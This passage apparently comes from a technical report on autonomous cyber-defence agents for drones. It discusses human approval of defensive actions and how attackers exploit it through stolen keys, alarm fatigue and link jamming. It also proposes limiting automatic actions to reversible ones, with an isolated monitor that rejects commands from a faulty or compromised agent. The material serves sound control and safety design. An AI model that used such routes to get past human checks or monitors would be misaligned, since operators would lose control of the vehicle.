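These arguments are strongest for keeping the vehicle under control and weaker for cleaning its computers, since code that waits for a certain date usually gives the owner time to investigate. An operator may know that a technician changed a file that morning or that the military is testing jammers nearby, and may see the same alarm on other vehicles. People can also preserve evidence before erasing anything. The CAGE results are another reason for caution, because a defender with a high score may still make many unnecessary repairs. On KEEP's own measure,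 only 45.6 percent of its Restore commands were correct.

Attackers can also exploit human approval. Someone with a copy of the operator's key could approve a harmful action, and frequent false alarms could lead a tired operator to approve everything. The system also needs a default for when nobody answers. An attacker who jams the link can block the defence if the default is to wait, or remove the human check if the default is to act. No single default is safe for every action, so designers have to set one for each, based on how much harm a wrong action or a delay would do.

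### Limiting automatic actions to reversible ones

One compromise lets the vehicle take only reversible actions on its own and leaves the rest to people. The vehicle may stop using a sensor but must keep recording its data. It may quarantine a suspicious file but not delete it, and block a computer's messages but not erase the computer. It may switch to a backup controller if it keeps a copy of the old one. Blocking is already reversible under the Canary rules, which let a drone unblock any neighbour it has blocked.

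The limit works only if something other than the defence agent enforces it. A monitor running beneath the agent, isolated from it as *M2MON* isolates its monitor from the autopilot, could reject any command outside the approved list. A faulty or compromised agent could then still waste time and block useful traffic, but it could not wipe the flight computer.

Even a reversible action can have permanent effects if it lasts too long. A hovering drone cannot recover the battery charge it uses, and a rescue team cannot use a message that arrives an hour late. Automatic actions therefore need an expiry time. For example, the inspection drone could block its companion computer for 60 seconds, then restore the connection unless new evidence appears or the operator extends the block. An attacker might wait for the block to end or provoke another one, so the drone also needs a limit on repeated blocks.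 When it reaches that limit, it should stop the mission and fly to a prepared landing site while it still has enough charge.

In some emergencies, every available action is irreversible. A drone that has lost its attitude estimate has to land or open its parachute immediately, without waiting for approval. The owner can decide in advance which conditions trigger this response, test how easily an attacker could create them, and choose routes where a sudden landing would do little harm. An inspection drone, for example, may need to stay on the side of the line it is inspecting that is away from homes.
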